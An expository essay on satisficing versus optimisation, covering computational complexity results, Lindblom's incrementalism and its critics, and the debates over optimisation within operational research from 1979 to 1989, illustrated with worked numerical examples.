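*Satisficing: Integrating Two Traditions* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of work and finds that researchers studied two different situations. Some studied risk, where the decision maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and satisficing typically does worse than optimising. Others studied uncertainty, where that knowledge is missing. These researchers often derived their satisficing strategies from observation, and found that they can be highly effective.

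The sale of the lathe fits this division. When the owner knows that offers run from 0 to 100, no rule can beat a threshold of 80. When she does not know the range, a falling threshold may do much better than a calculated one, or slightly worse. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) treat rationality as a fit between the mind and its environment. On that view, whether the falling threshold is a good rule depends on the kind of market the seller is in.

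### How much computation still limits

The limit on calculation has changed more than any other limit Simon described. He wrote about methods made for desk calculators and early computers, and he expected the advice to decision makers to change as computers and mathematics improved. Solvers can now prove plans optimal in some models with hundreds of thousands of variables, which raises the question of how much of his case still rests on computation.

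Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size. They call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. The class NP contains those whose proposed solutions are easy to check. For example, anyone can add up the distances on a delivery route and confirm that the total is under 500 kilometres, even if the route was hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in NP.

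The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With 1 for true and 0 for false, that condition becomes x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1, an ordinary linear constraint on whole numbers. An efficient algorithm for every integer program, the kind of model used for the baggage handlers' rota, would therefore efficiently solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, which makes integer programming NP-hard.

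Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, that is, that P ≠ NP. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, mention the many failed attempts to find one, but they are more impressed that a single success would make every problem in NP easy. They stress that this is not a proof.

NP-hardness gives satisficing only limited support. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the size grows, and this week's rota may be an easy case. Finding any solution that meets a set of requirements, as a satisficer with fixed standards must, can also be NP-hard, as it is in 3-SAT. A manager who insists on a rota with at most 18 people may therefore have as much trouble as one who wants the smallest possible number. Satisficing saves computation when the standards are modest, or when the manager relaxes them after a failed search.

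Even a solution guaranteed to be close to the optimum can be too hard to compute. Suppose a city wants a guard at one or both ends of every street, with guards at as few junctions as possible. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists among its results. Together with earlier theorems, the proof implies that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

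Even if P is not equal to NP, NP-hard problems might be only moderately slow to solve. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would rule this out for 3-SAT. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for n variables. If c were 0.1, the minimum number of steps would double with every ten extra variables.

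OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. By late November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. In the exponent, a multiplier of roughly log log n / √(log n) replaces the fixed c, and it shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, the multiplier is about 0.97 for a million variables and still about 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables.

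Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that algorithms for many other problems could not be made much faster. Those arguments have lost their support, though Fortnow and Gasarch note that the conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm gives planners nothing they can use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory. It also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of places, which is central to many delivery models, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

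Huiberts explains that mathematicians have had an efficient algorithm for linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement, since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. But the guaranteed limit on that algorithm's arithmetic steps rose with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI's algorithm of November 2026 removes this dependence, so the limit for the workshop's model is the same whether the profit is 50 or 50.0371. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a related advance, an efficient algorithm for finding the best strategy in certain two-player games that involve chance. The new linear programming method does not handle whole-number requirements, and integer programming remains NP-hard.

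It is still unknown whether P equals NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the classes VP and VNP are different. This is an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P does not equal NP, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for that claim since the late 1970s.

Whether P equals NP might matter less to practical planning than the theory suggests. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, examples of real-world problems that would still need P to equal NP are running out. That is one theorist's judgement, and no solver can yet handle some industrial models. But his judgement and the measured progress of solvers now make computational difficulty a weak reason for satisficing when a sound model of moderate size already exists.

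Better algorithms do not weaken Simon's argument from missing knowledge. Even with an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, the Milwaukee officials would not have known what a dollar of play supervision achieves, and the owner would not know whether anyone will pay more than 70 for her lathe. She can find that out only by paying for another advertisement.

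## The case for small steps

The Milwaukee officials could not calculate the best way to divide the playground budget, but they could have moved a small sum from upkeep to supervision for one summer and looked at the result. If they liked it, they could have moved a little more the next year, and if not, they could have moved the money back. Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) that governments make most of their policy this way and are usually right to. The article became one of the most cited in public administration.

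In the comprehensive method, one of two that Lindblom compared, officials settle their objectives, list the policies that might serve them, predict every important consequence of each, and choose the best. He saw operational research as a successful form of this method, but only on fairly small problems. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) quoted Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who called operations research "the art of suboptimizing". Hitch thought a simple model could capture most of what matters in controlling traffic on New York's George Washington Bridge, but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

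Lindblom argued that nobody can carry out the comprehensive method on complex problems. An official who plans a farm programme cannot trace how a change in farm incomes will affect migration to the cities, then family ties, then the need for social security, then taxes. Anyone who tries will leave things out by accident.

### Comparing a policy with its neighbours

Lindblom called his alternative the method of successive limited comparisons. Most people now call it incrementalism. Officials consider a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, study only the differences, choose one, and expect to come back to the problem soon.

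Comparing small changes takes much less data. As Lindblom pointed out, nobody has a theory of juvenile delinquency good enough to predict the combined effect of schools, housing, jobs and policing. But officials choosing between two similar court procedures can look at what happened after similar changes in the past.

A little algebra shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a city runs 20 services, spends xᵢ on service i, and gets a benefit of vᵢ(xᵢ) from it. The total benefit is v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v₂₀(x₂₀). Moving an amount d from service 1 to service 2 changes this total by:

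[v₂(x₂ + d) − v₂(x₂)] − [v₁(x₁) − v₁(x₁ − d)]

The other 18 services cancel out, so the city needs only two differences to judge the small change. To find the best budget, it would need to know all 20 benefits over a wide range of spending. But the other services cancel out only if the services do not affect each other. If supervised play keeps teenagers out of trouble, it also changes the benefit of police spending, and the city has to estimate that too.

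The Milwaukee officials lacked even the two differences, though a summer's trial might have supplied them. Lindblom's argument tends to obscure a drawback of such trials. Small steps need fewer facts beforehand, but they usually have small effects, which can take many more observations to detect. Suppose the workshop's weekly profit varies with a standard deviation of 300 for reasons unrelated to the plan. Making two more of the first product each week should add 100. For that gain to reach twice its standard error, a common test for telling an effect from chance, the owner would need about 72 weeks of accounts from before the change and 72 from after it. If she made ten more instead, which should add 500, she would need about three weeks of each.

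Lindblom's officials also choose their ends and means together. Most people cannot say in the abstract how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, but they can choose between two actual proposals that offer different amounts of each. They often learn what they value by making such choices.

If people never state their objectives, they need another test of a good policy, and Lindblom proposed agreement on the policy itself. He cited a suggestion that Congress kept agreeing to extend old-age insurance because liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes and conservatives hoped to weaken union demands for private pensions. The Milwaukee officials could likewise have agreed on a budget without agreeing on the purpose of playgrounds.

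People who decide in small steps will make mistakes, but each step tests the predictions behind the last one, and they can usually undo a small mistake quickly. They do not expect any one decision to settle the matter, so they do not need to predict the distant future.

Under this method, officials deliberately ignore some important consequences. Lindblom thought this acceptable because other people would defend the interests they neglected. In his example, a president proposes a large highway programme for defence, traffic and economic development, without considering the owners of toll roads or how to share federal money fairly among the states. In Congress, representatives of the states and the toll roads speak up and get the proposal changed. Years later, churches may notice that people go driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and start looking for a remedy. Lindblom wrote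 that "almost every interest has its watchdog", but he did not claim that every watchdog was strong enough.

### Eleven policies on a line

Small steps can also lead to a dead end. Imagine a government can choose among eleven policies, numbered so that neighbours differ only slightly. The values below show how good each would be.

| Policy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
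| Value | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The government starts at policy 1, with a value of 5. It compares policies 0 and 2, and moves to 2, which has a value of 6. Both neighbours of policy 2 have a value of 5, so it stops there. The best policy is number 8, with a value of 9, but the nearest policy better than number 2 is five places away, and the four in between are all worse. Slightly bigger steps would therefore not help.

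The result depends on the starting point. A government that starts anywhere from 0 to 4 ends at policy 2, and one that starts anywhere from 6 to 10 ends at policy 8. From policy 5, both neighbouring policies are improvements, so the outcome depends on which one the government tries.

The line also shows how incrementalism differs from satisficing. Incrementalism limits where people search, while satisficing determines when they stop. People can search nearby or more widely, and in either case they can stop at a good enough option or look for the best one. The next table gives the results of starting from policy 1 for someone who wants a value of at least 7 and for someone who wants the highest value they can find.

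| | Accepts the first policy worth at least 7 | Keeps going while it can find something better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks only at neighbouring policies | gets stuck at policy 2 and misses the target | ends at policy 2, worth 6 |
| Looks at policies anywhere on the line | accepts 7, 8 or 9, whichever turns up first | ends at policy 8, worth 9 |

Lindblom distinguished small steps from satisficing, listing Simon's satisficing as another way to simplify a decision. Formal models can also separate the two. *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2006) assumes that the winning party keeps its platform while the loser searches for a new one, and makes a separate assumption about how widely the loser searches.

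Dantzig's simplex method moves in small steps and still finds the optimum, because linear programs are convex, which means, roughly, that they have no separate peaks with a valley between them. *Hill climbing*, a reference article on such methods, explains that on other problems they may find only a local peak. One common remedy is to start again from somewhere else. On the line of policies, a search that starts at random and always moves to the better neighbour has a 6 in 11 chance of ending at policy 8. The chance that at least one search ends there is 79 per cent with two independent starts and 91 per cent with three.

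A government cannot easily restart its search from policy 9, as a computer can, but it may be able to copy a neighbouring country that happened to start there.

### The critics, and Lindblom's reply

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Where these conditions fail, as they might in a newly independent country or after the invention of a new weapon, past experience is a poor guide and small improvements are not enough. Dror also worried that officials would use Lindblom's article as a scientific excuse for inertia.

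The condition about present policies has a counterpart in later work on firms. Rasmusen (1992) showed that if managers' estimates of new ideas contain random errors, and their present practice is better than an idea picked at random, they should reject any idea that does not look substantially better than what they have. Suppose that untried ideas are worth 4 on average, and that their true values and the errors in estimating them follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The best guess of an idea's true value is then halfway between its estimate and 4. A firm whose present practice is worth 6 should therefore adopt an idea only if its estimate is above 8, and a firm whose practice is worth 7 should require an estimate above 10.

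Caution can therefore be rational, especially for successful firms. But by the same calculation, a firm whose present practice is worth only 3 should adopt any alternative with an estimated value above 2, even if it looks slightly worse. This supports Dror, because the case for staying close to present practice depends on that practice being fairly good.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that incrementalists overlook the large decisions that set the direction for the small ones. American defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output at the start of the Korean War, then stayed near the new level for years. The small yearly adjustments followed from that one large decision. Etzioni also argued that bargaining among interest groups neglects poor or unorganised people, who have no effective watchdog.

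His own proposal, mixed scanning, combines a rough survey of the whole field with a close look at the parts that seem to need it. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, one with a wide view and little detail, and the other pointed at whatever the first picks up. On the line of policies, suppose that a government at policy 2 can estimate the value of every policy, but that each estimate may be wrong by almost 2 in either direction. The estimated value of policy 8 will then be above 7, and the estimate for every policy worth 5 or less will be below 7. If the government picks the distant policy with the highest estimate, it will land on 7, 8 or 9, and small steps will take it the rest of the way.

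But if the errors can be almost 4, policy 8 might look like a 5 and policy 5 like a 7, and the government could jump from a tolerable policy to one of the worst. Mixed scanning therefore needs at least rough information about distant policies, and Lindblom doubted that officials usually have even that.

In 1980 the political scientist Ian Lustick argued that small steps mislead when a policy's early results are a poor guide to its later ones. Some policies have little effect until they pass a threshold. For example, a city that tests public transport by running one bus a day will probably conclude that nobody wants buses, even if many people would use a frequent service. Other policies do harm that appears only after many years.

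Lindblom answered many of his critics in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He distinguished small steps in politics from a narrow style of analysis, two things people had often confused. He argued that small steps need not be slow, because a quick series of them can change a country more than an occasional large reform, and that they arouse less opposition. He still thought complete analysis impossible, but he now recommended that analysts choose their shortcuts deliberately and accepted that they could usefully think about radical alternatives.

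He conceded more about the watchdogs. By then he believed that business had a privileged position in American politics and that bargaining hardly dealt with the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth. A lack of open disagreement on those questions might only mean that people had learned not to raise them.

His point about speed does not answer the problem of policy 2. A faster series of improving steps would only get the government to the dead end sooner. To reach policy 8, it has to accept several steps that make things worse, so it needs some reason beforehand to expect something better after them.

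### Which claims survive a formal model

Neither side could settle the dispute with words and examples, so Jonathan Bendor, a political scientist at Stanford, turned Lindblom's argument into mathematics. In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) examined three claims: that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly, to have several decision makers working on it, and to search close to the present policy.

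He found that repeated attempts and multiple decision makers help if policies in different areas do not conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. Under other realistic kinds of conflict, they can fail. Suppose, for example, that each step by a roads agency makes drivers better off by 3 and park users worse off by 4, while each step by a parks agency makes park users better off by 3 and drivers worse off by 4. Every step succeeds by the agency's own measure. Yet after each agency has taken ten steps, both groups are worse off by 10, and more steps would make both worse off still. If each step harmed the other group by only 1, both groups would be better off by 20.

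Lindblom could reply that the parks agency would act as a watchdog and block the new roads. The agency could do this only if it noticed in time and had the power to block them.

Bendor found that Lindblom's best-known claim, that policymakers should search for options close to current policy, held up worst and was invalid in many realistic settings. Later work by Callander (2008) points to a related danger. It models voters who learn what policies do only by trying them, one election after another. These voters often find good policies, but they can also get stuck with poor ones.

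*Incrementalism* (Bendor, 2015), published twenty years after Bendor's model, judged Lindblom's criticism of the comprehensive method to be the stronger half of Lindblom's work. Evidence that people have limited mental capacity, and that conflicting preferences shape policy, had grown since 1959. Incrementalism had almost disappeared from research as a complete method, but its parts were succeeding separately, especially local search, step-by-step adaptation and the use of many minds. These were common in computer science and in operational research itself, often combined with optimisation as the rule for choosing among the options found.

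Clausen (2015), in *Jonathan Bendor*, describes how he would combine such parts, using the hypothetical case of a hospital whose patients miss appointments. A mixed team divides the problem among small groups, one of which studies what other hospitals do. The team finds that a small change, sending reminders 24 hours ahead instead of 72, works better. It also learns that some patients have nobody to look after their children, so it borrows an idea from exercise clubs and opens a crèche, a solution it would not have reached by adjusting the reminders.

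Optimisers have borrowed from Lindblom's side too. Brown and Rosenthal limit how far a new plan can depart from the last one, which is a form of incrementalism inside an optimisation model. Khan and colleagues go further in a paper on land use, where a region cannot change overnight from its present layout to the best one. They look for a sequence of workable, minimally disruptive steps from one to the other. These steps have a definite goal, but someone must first supply a model good enough to identify it.

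## The attack on optimisation within operational research, 1979 to 1989

Russell Ackoff, who had helped to build operational research, attacked it more harshly than Lindblom, an outsider, did. Ackoff co-wrote one of the subject's first textbooks, served as president of the Operations Research Society of America in the 1950s, and helped to found one of the first university departments in the field, according to INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009). In *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, he and Sasieni taught students that the aim is always to find an optimal or near-optimal solution.

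In 1972 Russell Ackoff told a joint meeting of American societies that such gatherings were wakes, at which speakers described how "messes were murdered by reducing them to problems". He opened his 1979 paper with the claim that "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried". In a 1987 "post mortem" for an American journal, he wrote of the field that "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me".

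Part of Ackoff's complaint concerned institutions. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003) reproduces a passage saying that OR had won wide acceptance by the mid-1960s and then came to prefer respectability to innovation. Ackoff mainly blamed academics and the professional societies, and partly himself because he had helped to start both. According to Pidd, he charged that practitioners were selecting and distorting problems to fit their favourite techniques. Lane and Rosenhead (1994) write in *Only Connect! Part I* that, in Ackoff's view, companies had as a result pushed OR down the hierarchy, where it dealt with minor matters.

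His other complaint was about method. He made it in a 1977 paper, "Optimization + Objectivity = Opt Out", and repeated it in 1979. It rests on five premises, some stronger than others.

### Ackoff's premises

**The model and the problem.** Ackoff argued that a model's optimum is the optimum of the real problem only if the model represents the problem faithfully. Jay Forrester, who founded the simulation method called system dynamics, had made a similar complaint around 1960. According to Lane's *With a Little Help from Our Friends*, he said that OR specialists simplified problems in pursuit of an optimum until the problems were "devoid of practical interest".

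Taken literally, the premise is false. The workshop's best plan is to make 50 of each product whenever the profit on the first product is between 40 and 80, so a model with a badly wrong profit figure can still give the right plan. A model can also be wrong about every plan and do little harm. Suppose its profit estimate for every feasible plan is within 100 of the true profit. The plan with the highest estimate may earn up to 100 less than estimated, and another plan may earn up to 100 more than estimated. Since the other plan's estimate was no higher, the chosen plan earns at most 200 less than the best one.

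This guarantee helps only someone who knows how large the errors are, and it does not cover errors in the constraints. If cleaning takes eight of the workshop's 100 hours, the workers cannot finish the plan of 50 and 50.

Adding detail to a model can make it look more realistic but deserve less trust. Rolfe Tomlinson, who had worked in the operational research group of Britain's National Coal Board, described this problem in a 1979 address, published as *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis* (Tomlinson, 1981). Managers object that a model uses average flows when short-term variations dominate. The analyst adds detail to satisfy them, but each addition brings more parameters and assumptions.

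Ackoff thought that managers rarely face one problem at a time. They usually face a system of problems that affect each other, which he called a mess. ISSS's *Mess Solution (Ackoff)* quotes him as saying that combining the best solutions to the separate problems does not produce the best solution to the mess.

Suppose a furniture maker earns 100 a week. The production manager works out that longer production runs would save 20. The sales manager works out that a wider range would bring in 30. Both are right, but long runs of many different products would fill the warehouse and cost 60.

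| Weekly profit | Present range | Wider range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present runs | 100 | 130 |
| Longer runs | 120 | 90 |

If each manager optimises separately, the firm ends up with 90, less than it started with. The best choice is to widen the range and leave the runs alone.

Ackoff's claim is still too strong, since the separate solutions would also be the best joint solution if the warehouse cost only 10. The example also doesn't count against optimisation, because solving a model that includes both decisions gives the 130 directly. The difficulty is getting the numbers. With 20 such yes-or-no decisions, an analyst who considers only the effects of single decisions and of pairs needs 210 figures, and managers in separate departments have little reason to collect the 190 that are for pairs.

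Tomlinson gave an example from his own research on how big to build things. His team concluded that there were many distinct problems of scale, which an academic could reasonably study separately. But a manager planning a hospital still had a single question, "How big?", and it did not help to be told that this was really ten separate questions.

Lane reports that Ackoff thought optimality irrelevant because organisations change so fast that a solution may be out of date by the time anyone applies it.

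How much this matters depends on how long the analysis takes. If a better plan is worth an extra 100 a week and conditions last ten weeks, an eight-week study leaves time to gain only 200, compared with 900 for a one-week study. Faster solvers have therefore weakened this premise for decisions a company can remake every day, such as prices or rotas, although they do not speed up collecting data or persuading managers.

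The premise still holds where nobody can revise the decision. Coal Board staff who planned a new colliery had to look ten to twenty years ahead, and no computer could shorten that period. But a satisficer's target or a small step would be no safer for such a decision, because both rely on experience of conditions that may not last.

In Ackoff's view, optimisation counts only what a plan achieves. It leaves out people's preference for one way of doing things over another and the value they place on the means themselves.

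Analysts can meet part of this objection. If the workshop's owner wants to make only the first product because she loves making it, the model shows that this would cost her 750 a week, and she can decide whether the pleasure is worth it. Analysts can treat the baggage handlers' dislike of working until 21:00 as a constraint or a second objective. Preferences about how people reach the decision are harder to handle. Handlers who want a say in their rota will not be content with one that an analyst has worked out for them, even if they would have chosen the same one.

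Ackoff argued that an analyst working on a particular case cannot be objective, because the people involved have conflicting values, and a study that suppresses the conflict will miss important issues. Lane notes that Ackoff accepted that science as a whole can be objective.

Tomlinson's experience supports him on individual studies. When one team of analysts took over a half-finished study from another, it invariably saw the problem differently. Tomlinson also conceded that models sometimes conceal "an outrageous partiality", but he valued them because an analyst can show others a model's assumptions so that they can challenge them. This gives a single organisation some of the mutual criticism that Ackoff thought made science objective, provided that people other than the client see the model and have the skill to question it.

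According to Pidd, analysts who believe they have considered all the data and made no mistakes treat disagreement as irrational. They then see putting the plan into practice as selling it to people who would agree if they understood it.

Together the premises make a good case against analysts who slowly optimise one part of the business for one client and then defend the answer as neutral. They do not show that the search for an optimum caused these faults. A manager who satisfices on only one part of the business makes the same mistake as the furniture maker's two managers.

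### Designing a future instead of predicting one

Ackoff called the practice he rejected "predict and prepare", in which analysts forecast the future and then work out how to cope with it. He thought successful organisations not only respond to their surroundings but can often change them. Pidd stresses that Ackoff did not object to analysing the consequences of an action beforehand, or to using OR for tactical work such as scheduling.

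His second 1979 paper proposed that planners should instead "design a desirable future and invent ways of bringing it about" (quoted in Lane). They begin with an idealised design. In *Idealized Design*, Ackoff (1993) explains that the people with a stake in an organisation describe what they would want it to be now if they could have whatever they wanted. They then plan how to close the gap between this design and the organisation they have.

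According to Pidd, this kind of planning has three features. People plan for themselves, with support from OR specialists. They keep planning, because the activity matters more than any document it produces. All levels of the organisation plan at the same time, taking account of each other.

Ackoff's planners have to start by agreeing on an ideal, which is almost the reverse of Lindblom's small steps from the present policy. If no small change would improve a government's policy, an agreed design would give the government a reason to accept some bad years on the way to a better one. But Lindblom's liberals and conservatives could agree to extend old-age insurance because they did not have to agree on an ideal.

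Design does not remove the need for forecasts either. An airport that redesigns its shifts and even renegotiates its timetable still has to estimate how many bags will arrive on a Friday in August.

Ackoff had tried planning with people in Mantua, a poor Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia where gangs fought. He worked at the nearby university and helped a residents' group that went on to produce a newspaper, organise a school service and start a local radio system. The residents had to keep their white advisers secret. Ackoff reported that the fighting stopped and suggested that the programme might be the greatest event in urban history. The INFORMS obituary says only that the improvement "must have been remarkable", and neither account includes a measurement.

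### Resolving, solving and dissolving

Ackoff ranked satisficing below optimisation, although people often count him among the advocates of satisficing because he attacked optimisation. Slides from the Water Education Foundation set out his four ways of treating a problem. People can absolve it by doing nothing, resolve it by accepting a less than optimal result (Simon's satisficing), solve it by finding the optimum, or dissolve it by redesigning the system that produces it.

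The eight hours the workshop loses to cleaning every Friday can illustrate all four. An hour of labour is worth 30. Suppose that dust spoils some products, and that the spoiled work costs 480/h a week when the workshop spends h hours a week cleaning. The total weekly cost of dust is then 30h + 480/h.

| Treatment | What the owner does | Weekly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolve | keeps the eight hours | 240 + 60 = 300 |
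| Resolve | tries five hours, finds the spoilage tolerable and stops there | 150 + 96 = 246 |
| Solve | calculates that four hours is best | 120 + 120 = 240 |
| Dissolve | fits an extractor, costing 100 a week, that removes the dust as the saws make it | 100 |

Satisficing saves 54 of the 60 hours of sweeping that optimising would save, a result Simon would have approved of. Ackoff would have objected that the owner and the analyst were both arguing about hours of sweeping when they could have eliminated the dust. He wrote in *Discontinuous Improvement* (2005) that dissolving a problem eliminates its causes, while solving it only changes their effects.

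The ranking depends on the figures, however. If the extractor cost 250 a week, four hours of sweeping would be better. A supporter of optimisation could also say that the extractor is simply one more option, and that the earlier model was incomplete without it. This is correct, but it does not help the owner think of an extractor. Ackoff's approach has the advantage of sending people to look for options nobody has listed. Optimisation can sometimes do this too, as when the baggage handlers' model gave the airport a reason to question its ban on split shifts.

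Ackoff still wanted planners to know the older methods. His *The Art and Science of Mess Management* (1981) distinguishes the clinician, the researcher and the design-oriented planner. The planner must know the tools of the other two well enough to use people who have those skills, and must also know how to design and invent.

Redesign takes imagination, but it also takes authority, which the workshop's owner has when ordering an extractor and an analyst three levels down in a large company lacks when trying to redesign the company. Sims (1981), in *The Practice of OR*, described attempts to work as Ackoff proposed and concentrated on the obstacles. By 2001 Pidd heard little of Ackoff's planning method, at least under its own name, though academics and practitioners had taken up other soft methods.

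### From seeking goals to learning

Peter Checkland, a British systems thinker, objected to the assumption that people can say what they are trying to achieve and then pursue it. The optimiser, the satisficer and even Ackoff's designer all make this assumption.

Checkland distinguished systems that somebody designed, such as a cuckoo clock, from human activity systems, in which people act deliberately and give their actions a meaning. Lane reports that Checkland criticised hard OR for treating human activity systems as if they were designed systems. Engineers can agree on what a cuckoo clock is for, but the two Milwaukee officials had no such agreement about playgrounds. On Checkland's view, they had no common objective to give an analyst.

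In a 1983 paper, Checkland placed OR in a family of "hard" systems approaches for finding a technical solution to a single, objectively defined problem. His alternative, soft systems methodology, helps people compare several views of a situation and find changes they can all accept even if they still disagree. Analysts using it promote learning and need not deliver a solution.

The argument is an objection to satisficing as much as to optimising. The workshop's owner who settles for a profit of 4,000 has stopped looking for the highest profit, but she still judges every plan by its profit. If her real concern is to stay on good terms with her staff, customers and bank, no threshold describes it well, because the work of maintaining those relationships is never finished.

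Lane notes that a study aimed at learning could, in principle, also go on forever. But Colin Eden, another developer of soft methods, observed in 1987 that managers gradually withdraw from a project once they feel it has produced enough for their present needs. They are satisficing in the inquiry instead of the plan, so Checkland's argument does not get rid of Simon's rule altogether.

### Official, reformist and revolutionary

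In a 1981 paper, Malcolm Dando and Peter Bennett tried to make sense of these quarrels by asking whether management science was going through the kind of crisis that Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, had described. Kuhn held that scientists normally share a set of assumptions, called a paradigm, about what counts as a problem, a method and a solution, and that from time to time a new paradigm replaces the old one.

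Dando and Bennett divided the field into official, reformist and revolutionary camps. They put Ackoff and Checkland among the reformists and predicted that the reformists would probably win. In Britain the reformists won a lasting place, but optimisation continued to grow and they did not replace the official camp. Kuhn's scheme may fit badly here, because a company can use both a linear program for its deliveries and a discussion workshop for its strategy, whereas astronomers cannot hold both that the sun goes round the earth and that it does not.

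In 1982, Jonathan Rosenhead and Colin Thunhurst made a revolutionary case in "A Materialist Analysis of Operational Research". They argued that capitalist society is full of coercive systems and that OR supports them and makes them look legitimate. They objected that OR had become a science for managers, and proposed a "self-management science" that would involve workers. The journal printed an editor's note to justify publishing such an openly political paper.

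The rota for the baggage handlers illustrates the critics' point. The airport's model minimises the number of staff, and the airport sees a split shift that needs five fewer people as a saving, but to the union it means five lost jobs. Pidd, who is not a radical, raises the same difficulty when he asks whose interests an improvement serves.

But the example also shows that the mathematics can serve either side. With the same staffing needs and the same 18 people, a union could ask for the rota with the fewest people working until 21:00. That rota has three people working until then, while one of the airport's equally good rotas has eight. The political critique therefore applies less to optimisation than to who can afford an analyst. Better workshops would not answer this critique if only managers attended.

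In 1986 Rosenhead argued that OR had served managers' interests and neglected other groups that could benefit from it, especially disadvantaged ones. Some analysts went to work for such groups. Lane and Rosenhead describe a case from 1991 in which an operational researcher helped women who were dissatisfied with local maternity services to work out what they wanted from a new hospital. The women then influenced its design. The researcher used a soft method and was also the person who reported the case.

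### The defence

Tomlinson gave the fullest reply by a practitioner, defending OR but little of what Ackoff had attacked. Speaking in Amsterdam in the summer of 1979, he called seven beliefs held by most practitioners near-truths, dangerous because they were partly right. They included the beliefs that OR is problem solving, that models are central to it, that every problem has a unique definition, and that all rigorous thought can be put into mathematics.

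Tomlinson used Ackoff's word "mess" to describe what he thought was central to a study. The study starts with a mess, "a situation of unease", and ends with a change in the real world. In between, the analyst builds a model, and the people who must decide come to understand their situation better. Tomlinson called the model essential but not central. He had often seen a manager learn so much during a study that by the end the manager could reach better answers than the model gave and no longer needed it.

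He had figures from the Coal Board to back this up. Over several years, only 15 per cent of its OR group's tasks were problem solving in the ordinary sense, where a client states a requirement and the analyst supplies an answer. Most of the rest was creating understanding, and the Board's managers supported this work enthusiastically.

Both sides can use these figures. They suggest that Ackoff's picture of analysts lost in technique did not fit at least one large British group. They also show how profitable ordinary problem solving could be. Tomlinson put the financial returns at more than twice the cost of the whole group. If all tasks cost about the same and nearly all the measurable savings came from that 15 per cent, each pound spent on problem solving returned about £13. However, the group calculated its own savings, and nobody estimated the monetary value of the understanding.

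Tomlinson also argued that OR could do both small tactical jobs and large strategic ones. The Coal Board moved its analysts between headquarters and the coalfields, because headquarters policies would fail if the people who wrote them did not know what would happen underground.

Other defenders objected that the critics had picked easy targets. In his memoir, *Operational Research in Seven Decades*, Dyson recalls a meeting in the 1970s at which a speaker, probably Rosenhead, presented a wicked problem (one with no agreed formulation) and an integer program unsuitable for it. Dyson pointed out that the program was badly formulated, and that an analyst can use such models to explore a question without expecting them to settle it. The audience did not welcome these remarks.

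Bouyssou thinks the whole diagnosis rests on misunderstandings. He points to a large OR literature on structuring problems, identifying the people affected, checking data and putting results into practice, which he finds hard to reconcile with the claim that the profession is obsessed with optima. But some of his evidence, such as the range of journals and editorial fields that American OR covered in 2002, comes too late to answer Ackoff, because the field may have changed since 1979.

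American practitioners were more divided than Ackoff's obituary for their field might suggest. The 1979 column *All Around the Model* urged them to seek the best answer rather than optimisation for its own sake. It warned that managers had already refused to buy such optimisation around 1960. *The Last Mohicans of OR* called Ackoff's challenge one of the most serious the field had faced and said its journals should debate it. Hansen (1989) replied directly to Ackoff that the classical approach based on mathematical programming was still valid.

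### What practitioners told the Commission

The OR Society's Commission, with its survey of practitioners, was in a position to replace some of this argument with evidence.

In the 1986 report, as Pidd summarises it, practitioners said they made little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques of OR, but commonly used statistics and other quantitative approaches. They believed success required political skill, meaning the ability to get things done in an organisation, and they also wanted to be scientific. Their work was varied and kept changing.

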